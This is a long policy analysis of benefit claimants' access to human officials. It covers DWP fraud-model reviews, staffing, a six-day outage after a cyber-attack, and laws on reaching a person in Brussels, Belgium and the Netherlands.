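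The assurance about staff also does not address the burden that reviews place on claimants. Jane, a 64-year-old from Bristol, told her story in Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026). The DWP does not require her to look for work or prepare for it, but it has repeatedly reviewed her claim since August 2024. The first review lasted almost a year and ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. The next began less than three months later, although the DWP is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews. The DWP apologised, then restarted that review in March 2026. It opened another on 12 November, again less than six months after the last one ended.

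Jane's doctor had told the DWP that she was at risk of suicide. When she rang the helpline in November, she says, a member of staff asked what she was "moaning about", since she was getting free money. Nothing indicates that a model picked her claim for review, and one case can't show how often this happens. But it does show why choosing whom to review is itself an important decision, because if software had chosen Jane, she would still have gone through the review, however carefully a person then decided the outcome.

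An earlier DWP model gives reason for caution. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes the department's own assessment, which found that the model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over, even though those referrals were less likely to be correct. In a made-up example, the model refers 100 of every 1,000 younger claimants, 50 of them correctly, and 150 of every 1,000 older claimants, 45 of them correctly. It wrongly puts 105 older people under suspicion, compared with 50 younger ones. Dana, who is 52, would be in the older group.

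Age was also the only protected characteristic for which the DWP had fully measured the potential for discrimination. Amnesty International told MPs that the design of the data systems prevented tests for bias by race or gender.

The DWP has deliberately withheld some of this information. An earlier annual report said that its fairness results gave no "immediate concerns of discrimination". According to Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, the department would not publish details of the assessment, arguing that fraudsters could learn how the model works. That concern is reasonable for the warning signs a model uses, but much weaker for error rates by age or disability, because knowing that a model wrongly flags too many 50-year-olds would not help anyone cheat.

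The DWP is well placed to test the new model because it already checks a random sample of claims to estimate fraud and error. It could mix randomly chosen claims with those the model selects and give them all to the same reviewers, without telling them which are which. Otherwise, reviewers might search harder through the claims the model had flagged. If they found mistakes in 20 per cent of the random claims and 22 per cent of the model's, the model would add very little. The comparison should also count reviews that raise someone's payment, since a good model ought to find people whom the DWP underpays.

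### When a flag stops the money

An unfounded review does more harm if the payment stops during it. The DWP used to pause Universal Credit applications that its AI fraud detector flagged, leaving people without money while officials investigated. By May 2024 it no longer did this routinely. Neil Couling, a senior official, told MPs that the change followed "feedback from claimants and elected representatives", according to *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. Some applications may still be paused, since only the routine use of pauses has ended.

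Public Law Project, a legal charity, then challenged the DWP's use of automation in these cases on behalf of the Work Rights Centre, a charity that advises people on employment and benefits. The case concerns how requests for advances are sorted for closer checks, and technology that Public Law Project says the DWP uses to investigate or suspend payments. Public Law Project's (2024) letter before legal action focused on when meaningful human involvement first occurs.

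The order of events can decide such a case. If software flags Dana's claim and an official reads the file before suspending her payment, the DWP can argue that a person made the decision. If the payment stops automatically and an official only opens the file a week later, nobody was involved in suspending it.

The challenge was still a potential claim when Public Law Project described it, and it isn't clear whether the Work Rights Centre later filed it in court. Claimants have no ruling in the matter to rely on. The outcome of a later case could also depend on when the payment stopped, because the more permissive UK rules on automated decisions do not cover decisions made before 5 February 2026.

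Claimants have had more success with an older principle, that an authority should hear from someone before taking their money. The DWP can deduct rent arrears and other rent payments from a claimant's Universal Credit and pay them to the landlord. In *Roberts*, the High Court ruled the department's scheme for doing this unlawful because staff did not have to give claimants a chance to respond first. *Universal Credit rent deductions scheme declared unlawful by High Court*, a commentary by the barristers' chambers Garden Court North, notes that no document expressly told staff they need not contact claimants. The judge still found that this was the policy.

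That could help other claimants challenge automated or partly automated processes. Anyone who thinks a computer process gives staff no chance to listen might not need to find a written instruction saying so. The chambers suggests the principle could extend to deductions for water or fuel. Whether it covers suspensions is less certain, since the DWP could argue that it sometimes has to stop a suspicious payment before asking questions.

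In Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service's *Q for Judicial Review* (2026), a claimant without a lawyer challenges a demand that she hand over unredacted transaction data to keep her payment. Q also argues that the DWP broke its own procedures in a routine review, which led to a suspension and a threat to close the claim. The court gave permission for the case in April 2026 and set a hearing for 20 and 21 August. The outcome is not clear. It seems reasonable for a claimant to want to black out a payment to a solicitor or a clinic. Unlike a fixed rule that treats any redacted statement as a failure to reply, a person at the DWP could decide whether the missing line mattered.

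### Ten minutes with a work coach

The March 2026 principle depends on jobcentres having enough staff for claimants to talk to. The MPs found that many appointments with work coaches last ten minutes or less, and that coaches spend too much of this time checking whether claimants have met their duties. If checking Dana's applications takes five minutes of a ten-minute appointment and updating her record takes two, she has three minutes left to explain why she wants to retrain as a bookkeeper.

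In the first half of 2024–25, the DWP had 2,100 fewer coaches than it thought it needed, or about three fewer in each of the country's 646 jobcentres. If the missing coaches had each held appointments for four hours a day, they could have seen about 50,000 more people a day for ten minutes each. Another committee of MPs thought the department's leaders seemed complacent about the effects on claimants. At a hearing of the Public Accounts Committee (2025), the chair said the DWP had since made its reductions in jobcentre support permanent.

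If AI saved a coach three minutes of searching and typing per appointment, the DWP could give Dana three more minutes of conversation. It could instead keep her appointment the same length and see more people, or employ fewer coaches. The government says it wants more time for conversation, but a department with too few staff will be tempted to use the saved time in other ways. Publishing the average length of appointments before and after the DWP introduces a tool would show whether claimants got the extra time.

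Responding to the committee's report, a government spokesperson said that jobcentres were changing so that coaches could focus on "tailored job support, not monitoring benefits". Most claimants would welcome that. But if benefits continue to depend on duties, someone or something still has to check whether claimants meet them, and the planned digital service could do much of the checking. Dana can currently explain a missed application to the coach who asks about it. If an app did the checking, she might lose that chance, even if her appointments became friendlier. In Australia, an automated system for enforcing duties left people trying to explain themselves after their payments had stopped.

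DWP staff describe similar pressures. In November 2026 the Public and Commercial Services Union published a survey of its members in the department, reported in Disability News Service's *Union report exposes how staffing crisis at DWP is harming ‘vulnerable’ claimants* (2026). Of the 4,744 members who responded, 76.6 per cent said there were not enough staff. One jobcentre worker wrote that staff were handling more cases by "telephone triage or signposting to online services", which worked less well for people with disabilities, poor literacy or no internet access. Another said that vulnerable claimants "receive inappropriate sanctions".

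The survey is useful for finding problems but not for measuring them. The union has more than 40,000 members in the DWP, so at most about 12 per cent responded, and those with the worst workloads may have been the most likely to respond. The union is also campaigning for more staff. But its members see things that can be missing from official figures, such as a claimant who stops replying after someone directs her to a website she can't use.

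The DWP replied that it keeps workloads and staffing under review, and that most of its staff felt valued in the latest civil service survey, but staff who feel valued can still have too many claimants. Training is a more relevant answer. In UK Parliament's *Unemployment* (2026), a reply to an MP about people who lose their jobs to AI, the department said that all coaches have an induction and continuing training, which now covers the growing use of AI in the labour market. Coaches also need to learn when to distrust an AI tool's answer about benefit rules, which is a different skill from advising people about changing jobs.

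### Six days without the website

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) noticed unusual activity on its systems on Thursday 26 November 2026 and closed its online services. The next morning it announced in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026) that regular payments would continue as normal. By Saturday it had confirmed a deliberate cyber-attack, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026). The prime minister later told MPs that AI had enabled the attack.

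Universal Credit claimants could not read their journals, report changes or make new claims online. Jobcentres and telephone lines stayed open, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the DWP moved 600 civil servants onto its phone lines.

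The DWP used these channels to collect the earnings figures that self-employed claimants must report every month, which it uses to work out their next payment. It asked claimants to bring the information to a jobcentre or had a case manager ring them, according to UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), a written answer to an MP. The phone calls show that the department can contact claimants itself when it needs something from them, and does not always have to leave a message in the journal and wait. It could also ring claimants before a sanction or suspension.

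New claimants mostly had to wait. Citizens Advice's *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack* told them to try each day, note when they tried and ask the DWP to backdate the claim once the system worked. Backdating protects a claimant's entitlement, but the money comes too late to pay that week's rent. Steve, from the Isle of Wight, could not log on to accept the conditions for receiving Universal Credit. A jobcentre coach might in principle have completed this step with him on paper. The Guardian reported that the delay could also affect his winter fuel payment and prescription costs.

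The department promised not to sanction claimants for anything the attack prevented them from doing. This was probably the most valuable protection, and it required no staff time. A claimant who missed an appointment did not have to reach the helpline before a deadline to keep her payment. She might still have had to prove later that the attack was the reason, so Citizens Advice recommended keeping a note of every call.

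It would be wrong to conclude that phones and jobcentres could replace the website. Several things made these six days easier than a longer failure:

- Staff got their internal systems back on the Friday, according to ThreatRoundup's *DWP Confirms It Was a Cyber-Attack as the Benefits Portal Stays Dark* (2026). Without those systems, a coach at a desk could have listened to Dana but done little for her.
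- The DWP makes about 2.5 million payments a day, and most went out without anyone having to call.
- Six days is a fifth of a month, so most self-employed claimants would not have reached the date for reporting their earnings.

The extra staff were few compared with the number of claimants. If each of the 600 took 30 calls a day, together they would have answered 18,000, or one for every 470 people on Universal Credit. They joined the department's usual call handlers, but pensioners and disabled people who had lost their own online services were also calling. The number of staff doesn't show how long callers waited or whether the person who answered could solve the problem. Corrina Roche, a carer from South Shields, told the Guardian that her payment had not arrived and that she faced overdraft charges. She needed someone who could find the payment, though the attack may not have caused the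 problem, since a small share of payments go wrong on any day.

Universal Credit was back online by 2 December. The next day, Peters (2026) reported in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* that access might still be intermittent.

### Who decides when a human is needed?

The government's principle could work in three ways: software could send a claimant to a person when it detects a problem, staff could decide who gets an appointment, or the claimant could ask for a person and the DWP would have to respond. The March 2026 post does not specify which, and it gives claimants no right to insist on access to a person.

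Often only the claimant knows that she needs to talk to a person. If Dana's father goes into hospital, the app will record that she has stopped applying for jobs and might offer her tips on motivation. A coach might notice a problem at the next appointment, but only if the DWP has not already judged that Dana can manage online. A system that relied on software or staff to spot the need would therefore have to be very good at detecting problems that claimants haven't reported.

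Asking for help does not guarantee it either. Jane asked several times to speak to the DWP's welfare team about the effect of the reviews on her mental health, and the department ignored her. She complained, then took the complaint to the Independent Case Examiner, which handles disputes that the DWP has not resolved. Complaining did not get her a conversation when she needed one, but in November 2026 the examiner upheld her complaint and recommended an apology and £100. The DWP told her the same day that it would not review her claim again.

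British claimants do have some enforceable rights, although each covers only part of the problem:

- Someone who disagrees with a benefit decision can normally ask the DWP to reconsider it and then appeal to an independent tribunal. This helps with a sanction but not with a confusing message in the journal.
- The right to human intervention under data protection law covers only significant decisions that were solely automated, so it doesn't apply if a coach took a meaningful part.
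- Equality law requires the DWP to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, which could include phone calls in place of online messages. Someone who simply struggles with websites would not qualify.

None of these gives Dana a general right to speak to someone who has the power to resolve her problem. She can ring the helpline from eight to six on weekdays, but the DWP provides that line as a service and can change its hours or staffing.

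A stronger right may come from a report by Alan Milburn, a former Labour minister, on young people who are not working or studying. He recommended a statutory entitlement to a place in education, training or work, with the practical and health support needed to take it up. In return, young people would face benefit cuts and stricter conditions. If ministers accepted only the conditions, they would add duties for coaches to explain and enforce without giving claimants a right to a coach's time.

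To turn "human when needed" into a right, the law would have to let the claimant decide when she needs one, set a time limit for the DWP to respond, and require that the person who responds can change her duties or restore her payment. The most useful addition would be to pause the process for any sanction or suspension once she asks for a person. The DWP did something close to this during the outage, when it promised that nobody would lose money for missing tasks they couldn't do while the website was closed.

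## Belgium and the Netherlands: laws on reaching a human at a public authority

Claimants in Brussels, unlike those in Britain, have a general right to contact a person at regional and local authorities. A 2024 law requires these authorities to offer a counter, a telephone line and a postal address alongside their websites. The Dutch parliament has debated a right to personal contact in social security but has not adopted one.

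These laws are about access to an authority, whether its website uses fixed rules, a machine-learning model or a plain online form. They are separate from the European and UK rights to human review of an automated decision.

### Counter, telephone and post

Three Brussels institutions, including the regional government, adopted the law jointly in January and February 2024. It lets people complete every procedure online and protects those who can't or don't want to. The protection is in article 13, quoted in full in the Constitutional Court's later ruling on the law, Grondwettelijk Hof's *Arrest nr. 126/2025* (2025). Authorities must:

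- help people with procedures and communication;
- introduce or keep an alternative to every online procedure;
- offer at least contact in person, by telephone and by post;
- provide adequate access and suitable opening hours, and publicise these arrangements.

People who have agreed to online communication can withdraw their consent at any time, but authorities don't have to offer an alternative for procedures that someone carries out professionally. Dana, for example, could ask for a paper form as a jobseeker, but perhaps not as a self-employed bookkeeper.

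The first draft was weaker because it required authorities to offer contact by post, as well as in person "and/or" by telephone, so an authority could have closed its counter. The Council of State, which advises on draft laws, wanted the government to show that this choice would include everyone, since not everyone has a telephone.

The council also noticed that the draft let people contact an official about an online procedure but did not clearly let them complete it any other way. An official could have explained the procedure to Dana, but she would still have needed a computer to complete it. The final text replaced "and/or" with "and", and added the duty to offer an alternative.

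The council had also wanted the law to specify the cost, minimum quality, opening hours and proximity of the service, but the final wording on these points is vague. A counter that opens two mornings a week might be "adequate" for an office with few visitors but not for an employment service.

The law also let authorities replace the three channels with other measures if the service was at least equivalent. They could skip inclusion measures that would be a disproportionate burden, as long as they assessed the burden beforehand and documented the assessment.

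### The case against the exceptions

Fourteen associations and two trade unions asked the Constitutional Court to strike out both exceptions. The associations included a literacy organisation, groups working on poverty and disability, and a human rights league. The applicants argued that counter, telephone and post were already the minimum, so any substitute would fall below it. One such substitute might be video tutorials for people who could not use an authority's website.

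The associations worried more about the burden exception. The law did not define a disproportionate burden, so an authority short of money might write an assessment and go fully digital. The associations also asked why such an authority should close its counter rather than its website.

Unia, Belgium's equality body, supported the challenge. It told the court that half of people aged 55 to 74 in Belgium were digitally vulnerable, as were 70 per cent of people with few qualifications and 60 per cent of people with a health problem. Someone like Dana, who is 52 and left school early, could easily struggle.

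The Brussels governments replied that no earlier rule had specifically stopped an authority from closing its counter. They said the new law covered bodies of very different sizes, and some might serve people better through home visits or by sharing a counter with another authority. They also denied that either exception allowed an authority to go fully digital. The associations answered that face-to-face contact was the only solution for many people, including those who can't read or have no telephone or fixed address.

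### What the Constitutional Court decided

On 25 September 2025 the court rejected the associations' challenge, but only on condition that authorities read the exceptions narrowly. This condition gave the associations much of what they wanted.

Under the court's reading, authorities must offer all three channels together. They can replace one only with something non-digital that is at least equivalent to each of the three. The press release *La Cour rejette le recours dirigé contre la législation bruxelloise* (Cour constitutionnelle, 2025) gives travelling visits and local sessions as examples. Video tutorials would not qualify, and a video call with an official presumably would not either, although it might be a useful extra.

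The court also held that an authority can't use the burden exception to drop the counter, telephone and post without an equivalent replacement. The exception may still excuse it from helping people with online forms because of the cost.

The constitution requires adequate measures that give people equal access to public services, but the court did not find that it requires these particular channels. Lawmakers can choose the details, so a future Brussels parliament could change the list. It would still need a reasonable justification for any significant cut in protection, because the constitution restricts backward steps in social rights.

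The ruling leaves some room for argument, because authorities decide what counts as "equivalent", under the supervision of the courts. The burden exception also still applies to the duty to offer an alternative to every online procedure. An authority might argue that Dana can ask questions at the counter but must submit her form online, a gap the Council of State noticed in the first draft. Dana would have a good answer, because the court also said that people must not lose effective access to a service for lack of a non-digital route. A counter that only sends her back to the website is unlikely to provide that access.

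### Using the right in Brussels

The court requires a counter, a telephone service and a postal option, but people in Brussels may not realise their right is this strong. The Brussels-Capital Region's public guide to the law, *"Digital Brussels" joint decree and ordinance*, describes a right to "at least one alternative", through a counter, telephone service or post. Someone who read only the guide could think a telephone line was enough.

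The guarantee may also take time to reach older services, because the region gives administrations five years to bring existing procedures into line. Article 13 allows the Brussels governments to set a date within the law's transition period when the access measures will apply to those procedures.

Someone who finds that an authority is breaking the rules can report it, but the associations told the court that reports could lead only to recommendations. They also doubted that vulnerable people would sue when they couldn't reach a service. That doubt is reasonable for anyone who has just lost their income.

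The court interpreted the law and did not examine how any office applied it. A simple test would be to send people without smartphones to each authority with an ordinary request, then count how many completed it that day. The employment service, Actiris, would be a good place to start because it appears to fall under the law as a regional public body, and it checks whether unemployed people in Brussels are looking for work.

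Unemployment benefit is a federal matter in Belgium, and the Brussels law does not bind federal bodies. Dana could use the law to insist on seeing someone at Actiris about her job search, but not to demand in-person service at the federal employment office if her payment went wrong.

### The federal plan for one free channel

A federal bill would partly fill that gap. The Brussels Times' *Citizens must also be able to physically contact government, says Minister* reports that Vanessa Matz, the minister for modernising government, wants all procedures of federal administrations and public companies to be available online by 2030. People would also have a right to complete them free through at least one non-digital channel. Matz said that 40 per cent of Belgians aged 16 to 74 were digitally vulnerable.

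The federal civil service's own policy and support department would monitor compliance and report every year. When Matz announced the plan, the bill still had to go to the Council of State and the national disability council for advice, and then to parliament.

The plan is clearer than the Brussels law in promising that people can carry out the procedure offline, not just contact someone about it. But it requires only one channel, while Brussels requires three. An authority could comply by offering only a postal address, which is probably the cheapest option but would do little to help someone who reads poorly. The Council of State questioned a similar choice in the first Brussels draft and has good reason to do so again. The Constitutional Court's requirement of effective access would also apply to a federal law.

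### A knowledgeable official in the Netherlands

The Dutch debate grew out of the childcare benefits scandal. In a lower house debate recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Wet handhaving sociale zekerheid* (2026), the social affairs minister, Thierry Aartsen, traced the scandal to an all-or-nothing approach. The first victims date from 2006 to 2008. When officials decided that parents did not qualify, they automatically reclaimed everything, without considering whether the parents were to blame or how the debt would affect them. A family with two children could owe more than €150,000 after four years.

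A parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy later called for the general administrative law act (Awb) to provide for more personal contact, according to an MP in the debate recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Staat van de rechtsstaat*. The Awb governs how Dutch public authorities make decisions and handle objections, so a right added there would apply to far more than benefit decisions.

The Dutch government drafted a bill to strengthen the safeguards in the General Administrative Law Act (Awb). PONT Data&Privacy's *Bill strengthening safeguard function Awb* (2025), a legal commentary, explains that every decision would have to include contact details. The government's explanatory notes say that people who receive fully automated decisions must be able to contact a knowledgeable official with access to the file. Suppose software cuts Dana's benefit because it counted one payslip twice. The official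 could open the file and see both entries, which a general helpline might not be able to do.

The contact would come after the decision, when Dana might already have lost money. Another part of the bill could help her earlier. The Awb requires authorities to hear people before some decisions, but it exempts many financial decisions in tax and social security. The bill would remove that exemption. An authority would have to hear someone before making a decision if she did not foresee it and it was likely to significantly affect what she could spend. Stopping a benefit would often meet both conditions.

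The bill would also give authorities more freedom to correct obvious errors without waiting for a formal objection. This would make the contact details more useful. If the official who finds the second payslip can also remove it, Dana might get her money back after one call.

None of this is law yet. In December 2025 the government promised to send parliament a progress letter in the first quarter of 2026. The letter was still unfinished in mid-June, according to an internal note (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Verzoek vaste commissie Binnenlandse Zaken om tijdige toezending brief voortgaan wetsvoorstel Awb*, 2026). A week later the interior minister announced that the government would revise important parts of the bill and introduce it in stages (Heerma, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026). The changes are meant to take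 more account of what agencies can manage, after agencies tested the plans and responded to the consultation.

Heerma did not say which parts would change or which would come first. Hearing people and answering their calls take staff time, so these duties could be among those the government delays or weakens. If it introduced the contact details first, claimants would have a number to call but might still lose money without first getting a hearing.

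### The conversation that agencies didn't want

A second Dutch bill deals with social security enforcement. It would apply to municipalities, the social insurance bank (SVB) and the employee insurance agency (UWV), which pays unemployment benefit. It would give them more room to issue a warning instead of a fine, and require them to consider how serious a breach was, whether the claimant was to blame and whether the authority had contributed to the problem.

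The bill also requires an authority to tell someone who has broken a rule what the rule is, even if the authority imposes no penalty. An earlier version required it to do this in a personal conversation. In a letter to parliament, *Beantwoording eerste termijn wetsbehandeling Handhaving sociale zekerheid* (2026), Aartsen explained that the agencies had judged this unworkable because it would be a heavy burden and a conversation would not always add anything. The government dropped the requirement and let the agencies choose how to inform people.

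The agencies' objection is reasonable for small mistakes. If an agency found 60,000 breaches a year and spent half an hour on each conversation, including preparation, it would need 30,000 hours, or 20 full-time staff at 1,500 hours a year. Many of those claimants may have sent in a form a day late and would be happy with a short letter.

A conversation could achieve much more when a large debt or a cut in benefit is at stake. If one breach in ten were that serious, the same agency would need two staff. The lower house considered a debt threshold for a different safeguard. Eerste Kamer's *Overzicht van stemmingen in de Tweede Kamer* (2026), an official overview of the votes, describes an amendment that would have made authorities check whether recovering money was proportionate whenever the debt exceeded three months' benefit. The MP who proposed the amendment wanted to avoid overloading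 the agencies with small debts, but withdrew it. A similar threshold could determine when an agency must talk to a claimant.

During the debate, the MP Mariëtte Patijn asked what would count as informing someone properly, and whether a letter with a link to a website would be enough. Aartsen left that to the agencies, arguing that some people want to talk while others prefer a letter they can reread and discuss with a neighbour. People do differ in this way, which is a reason to let the claimant choose, but the bill leaves the choice to the agency. The lower house also rejected an amendment that would have required agencies to put the information in writing, so a claimant can't insist on a letter.

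Another MP asked how many extra staff the whole bill would require. Aartsen did not have the figure with him, but said that the agencies had tested the bill and found it workable. He also expected fairer decisions to save work by reducing objections and appeals. Personal conversations might also prevent disputes, so an estimate of their cost should account for the work saved.

In research from 2022, summarised in a government letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2023), Dutch respondents thought that people who break a rule should be able to explain themselves in person, though they also generally believed that rules are rules.

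The bill's other protections also depend on contact. The lower house adopted an amendment under which an authority should normally not penalise a claimant who makes a plausible case that she made a mistake. Say Dana forgets to report two days' pay for a stocktaking job. She has to explain what happened to benefit from this rule, but she may not learn that an explanation could help from a letter she doesn't fully understand. Aartsen wrote that agencies will contact people when they see signs that a decision would be disproportionate, but like Britain's "human when needed", this relies on the agency to spot the problem.

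### The Patijn motion

On 30 June 2026, Patijn noted in *Motie van het lid Patijn* (2026) that the bill gave no right to personal contact. She asked the government to investigate how and how soon it could still create one, and to report back before the law took effect.

Aartsen supported the idea and left the decision to the House, but he ruled out writing an unconditional right into this law, saying that the Awb already contained one. That seems to overstate what the Awb provides. The act requires authorities to hear people but exempts many financial decisions, and the government drafted new contact rules to strengthen it.

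On 2 July the lower house passed both the bill and the motion, but with different majorities. The centre-right VVD and the far-right PVV voted for the bill but against the motion. Two other right-wing parties, FVD and JA21, opposed the bill but did not vote against the motion. Support for personal contact therefore extended beyond the parties that wanted milder enforcement.

The motion asks the government to investigate but does not create a right. The Senate was still considering the bill in late July, according to the legislative tracker BILL's *Wet handhaving sociale zekerheid* (2026). If the Senate approves it, the government will set the starting date by royal decree, and can choose different dates for different parts. The government's answer to Patijn is also due by that date.

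### Better terms for customers?

Some rules for private companies are more specific about how people reach a human. Under California's AB 1609, from January 2027, a customer must reach a person within 15 minutes or get a callback within one business day. New York City has also proposed a customer service rule. Both are meant for customers of businesses, not benefit claimants.

EU law gives a narrower right to people who buy financial services at a distance, such as a loan or insurance policy on a website. Under a 2023 directive that has applied since June 2026, a consumer dealing with an online tool such as a chatbot can ask for a person before signing the contract, and in justified cases afterwards. The directive covers traders, which can include publicly owned companies, so a state-owned bank that sells loans could fall under it. An agency that decides a benefit claim would not, because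 it is not selling the claimant anything.

So a bank customer can ask a person to explain a loan she is free to refuse. A benefit claimant needs an explanation more, because she can't take her claim to another agency.

### Five design points

The European rules differ on five points that matter to a claimant:

| Rule | Who is covered | What triggers contact | Timing | Power of the person reached | Remedy |
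|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels law | Users of Brussels public authorities | The user chooses a non-digital channel | Suitable opening hours, but no deadline for an answer | Not specified | A report to the oversight body, or a court case |
| Belgian federal plan | Users of federal administrations and public companies | The user chooses the non-digital channel on offer | No deadline announced | Not specified | Yearly monitoring |
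| Dutch Awb bill | People who receive a decision from a public authority | The decision, which includes contact details | After the decision, with more hearings beforehand | Knows the subject and can see the file | Objection and appeal against the decision |
| Dutch enforcement bill | Benefit claimants who have broken a rule | The authority finds a breach | After the breach | The agency may send only a letter | Objection and appeal against a penalty |
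| EU rule on financial services | Consumers buying at a distance | The consumer asks | Before the contract, sometimes after | Can explain the service | Enforcement under national consumer law |

Brussels has the strongest rule on access. It covers ordinary questions as well as disputes, and users don't have to show that they are vulnerable or that software made the decision. The Dutch enforcement bill lets the agency decide, so a claimant who wants to talk needs an official to agree that a conversation would help.

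California's time limit would be a useful addition to any of these rules. Brussels requires suitable opening hours, but a telephone line can be open all day while nobody answers it. A time limit would also make complaints easier to prove, since a call log showing a 50-minute wait is clearer evidence than an argument about "adequate" access. The parliamentary papers behind the Brussels law do mention waiting times, but the standard in them is that a service should be at least as good as it was before digitisation, which helps little if the queues were already long.

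The Awb bill is the most specific about whom the claimant reaches. An official who knows the subject and can see the file should be able to explain the decision. The bill does not settle whether that official can change the decision when the problem is not an obvious error. If Dana's benefit was cut because an official thought that caring for her father was no excuse, the official who answers her might disagree but have to tell her to file an objection.

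Both Belgian rules have weak remedies. If an authority doesn't answer its phone, a critical annual report may embarrass it but won't restore anyone's payment. A stronger remedy would automatically extend a claimant's deadline when she can show that she tried to get through in time.

### A letter and a phone call that change nothing

Suppose Dana's payment stops on the first of the month, four days before her rent is due, because the agency has no record of her medical certificate. She handed it in at the counter, where someone scanned it into the wrong file.

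If the agency offers only post, Dana writes on the second and gets a reply three weeks later. The agency has provided a free, non-digital channel, as the Belgian federal plan would require, but Dana has missed her rent. If her letter leaves out the date of her visit to the counter, nobody can ask her for it immediately, so the agency may have to write back and she loses more time.

Dana calls a telephone line with a 15-minute limit on waiting and reaches a person within minutes. The call handler is sympathetic but can see only that a document is missing. He can't search other files or restart a payment, so the decision is unchanged when the call ends. He sends a message to the team that can do these things, which has ten working days to answer.

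The Brussels ruling might not help her either. It requires any substitute to be as good as the counter, telephone line or postal service it replaces. If the people answering the telephone have no power over payments, the agency could replace the telephone line with local sessions run by staff who also lack that power.

Agencies have good reasons not to let every call handler restart payments. A fraudster could pretend to be a claimant, and a handler who takes 30 calls a day can't study each file. But agencies could let the handler put the stoppage on hold for a few days and pass the case to an official who must ring Dana back before the hold ends. That official could then look for the certificate while Dana still had the money for her rent.
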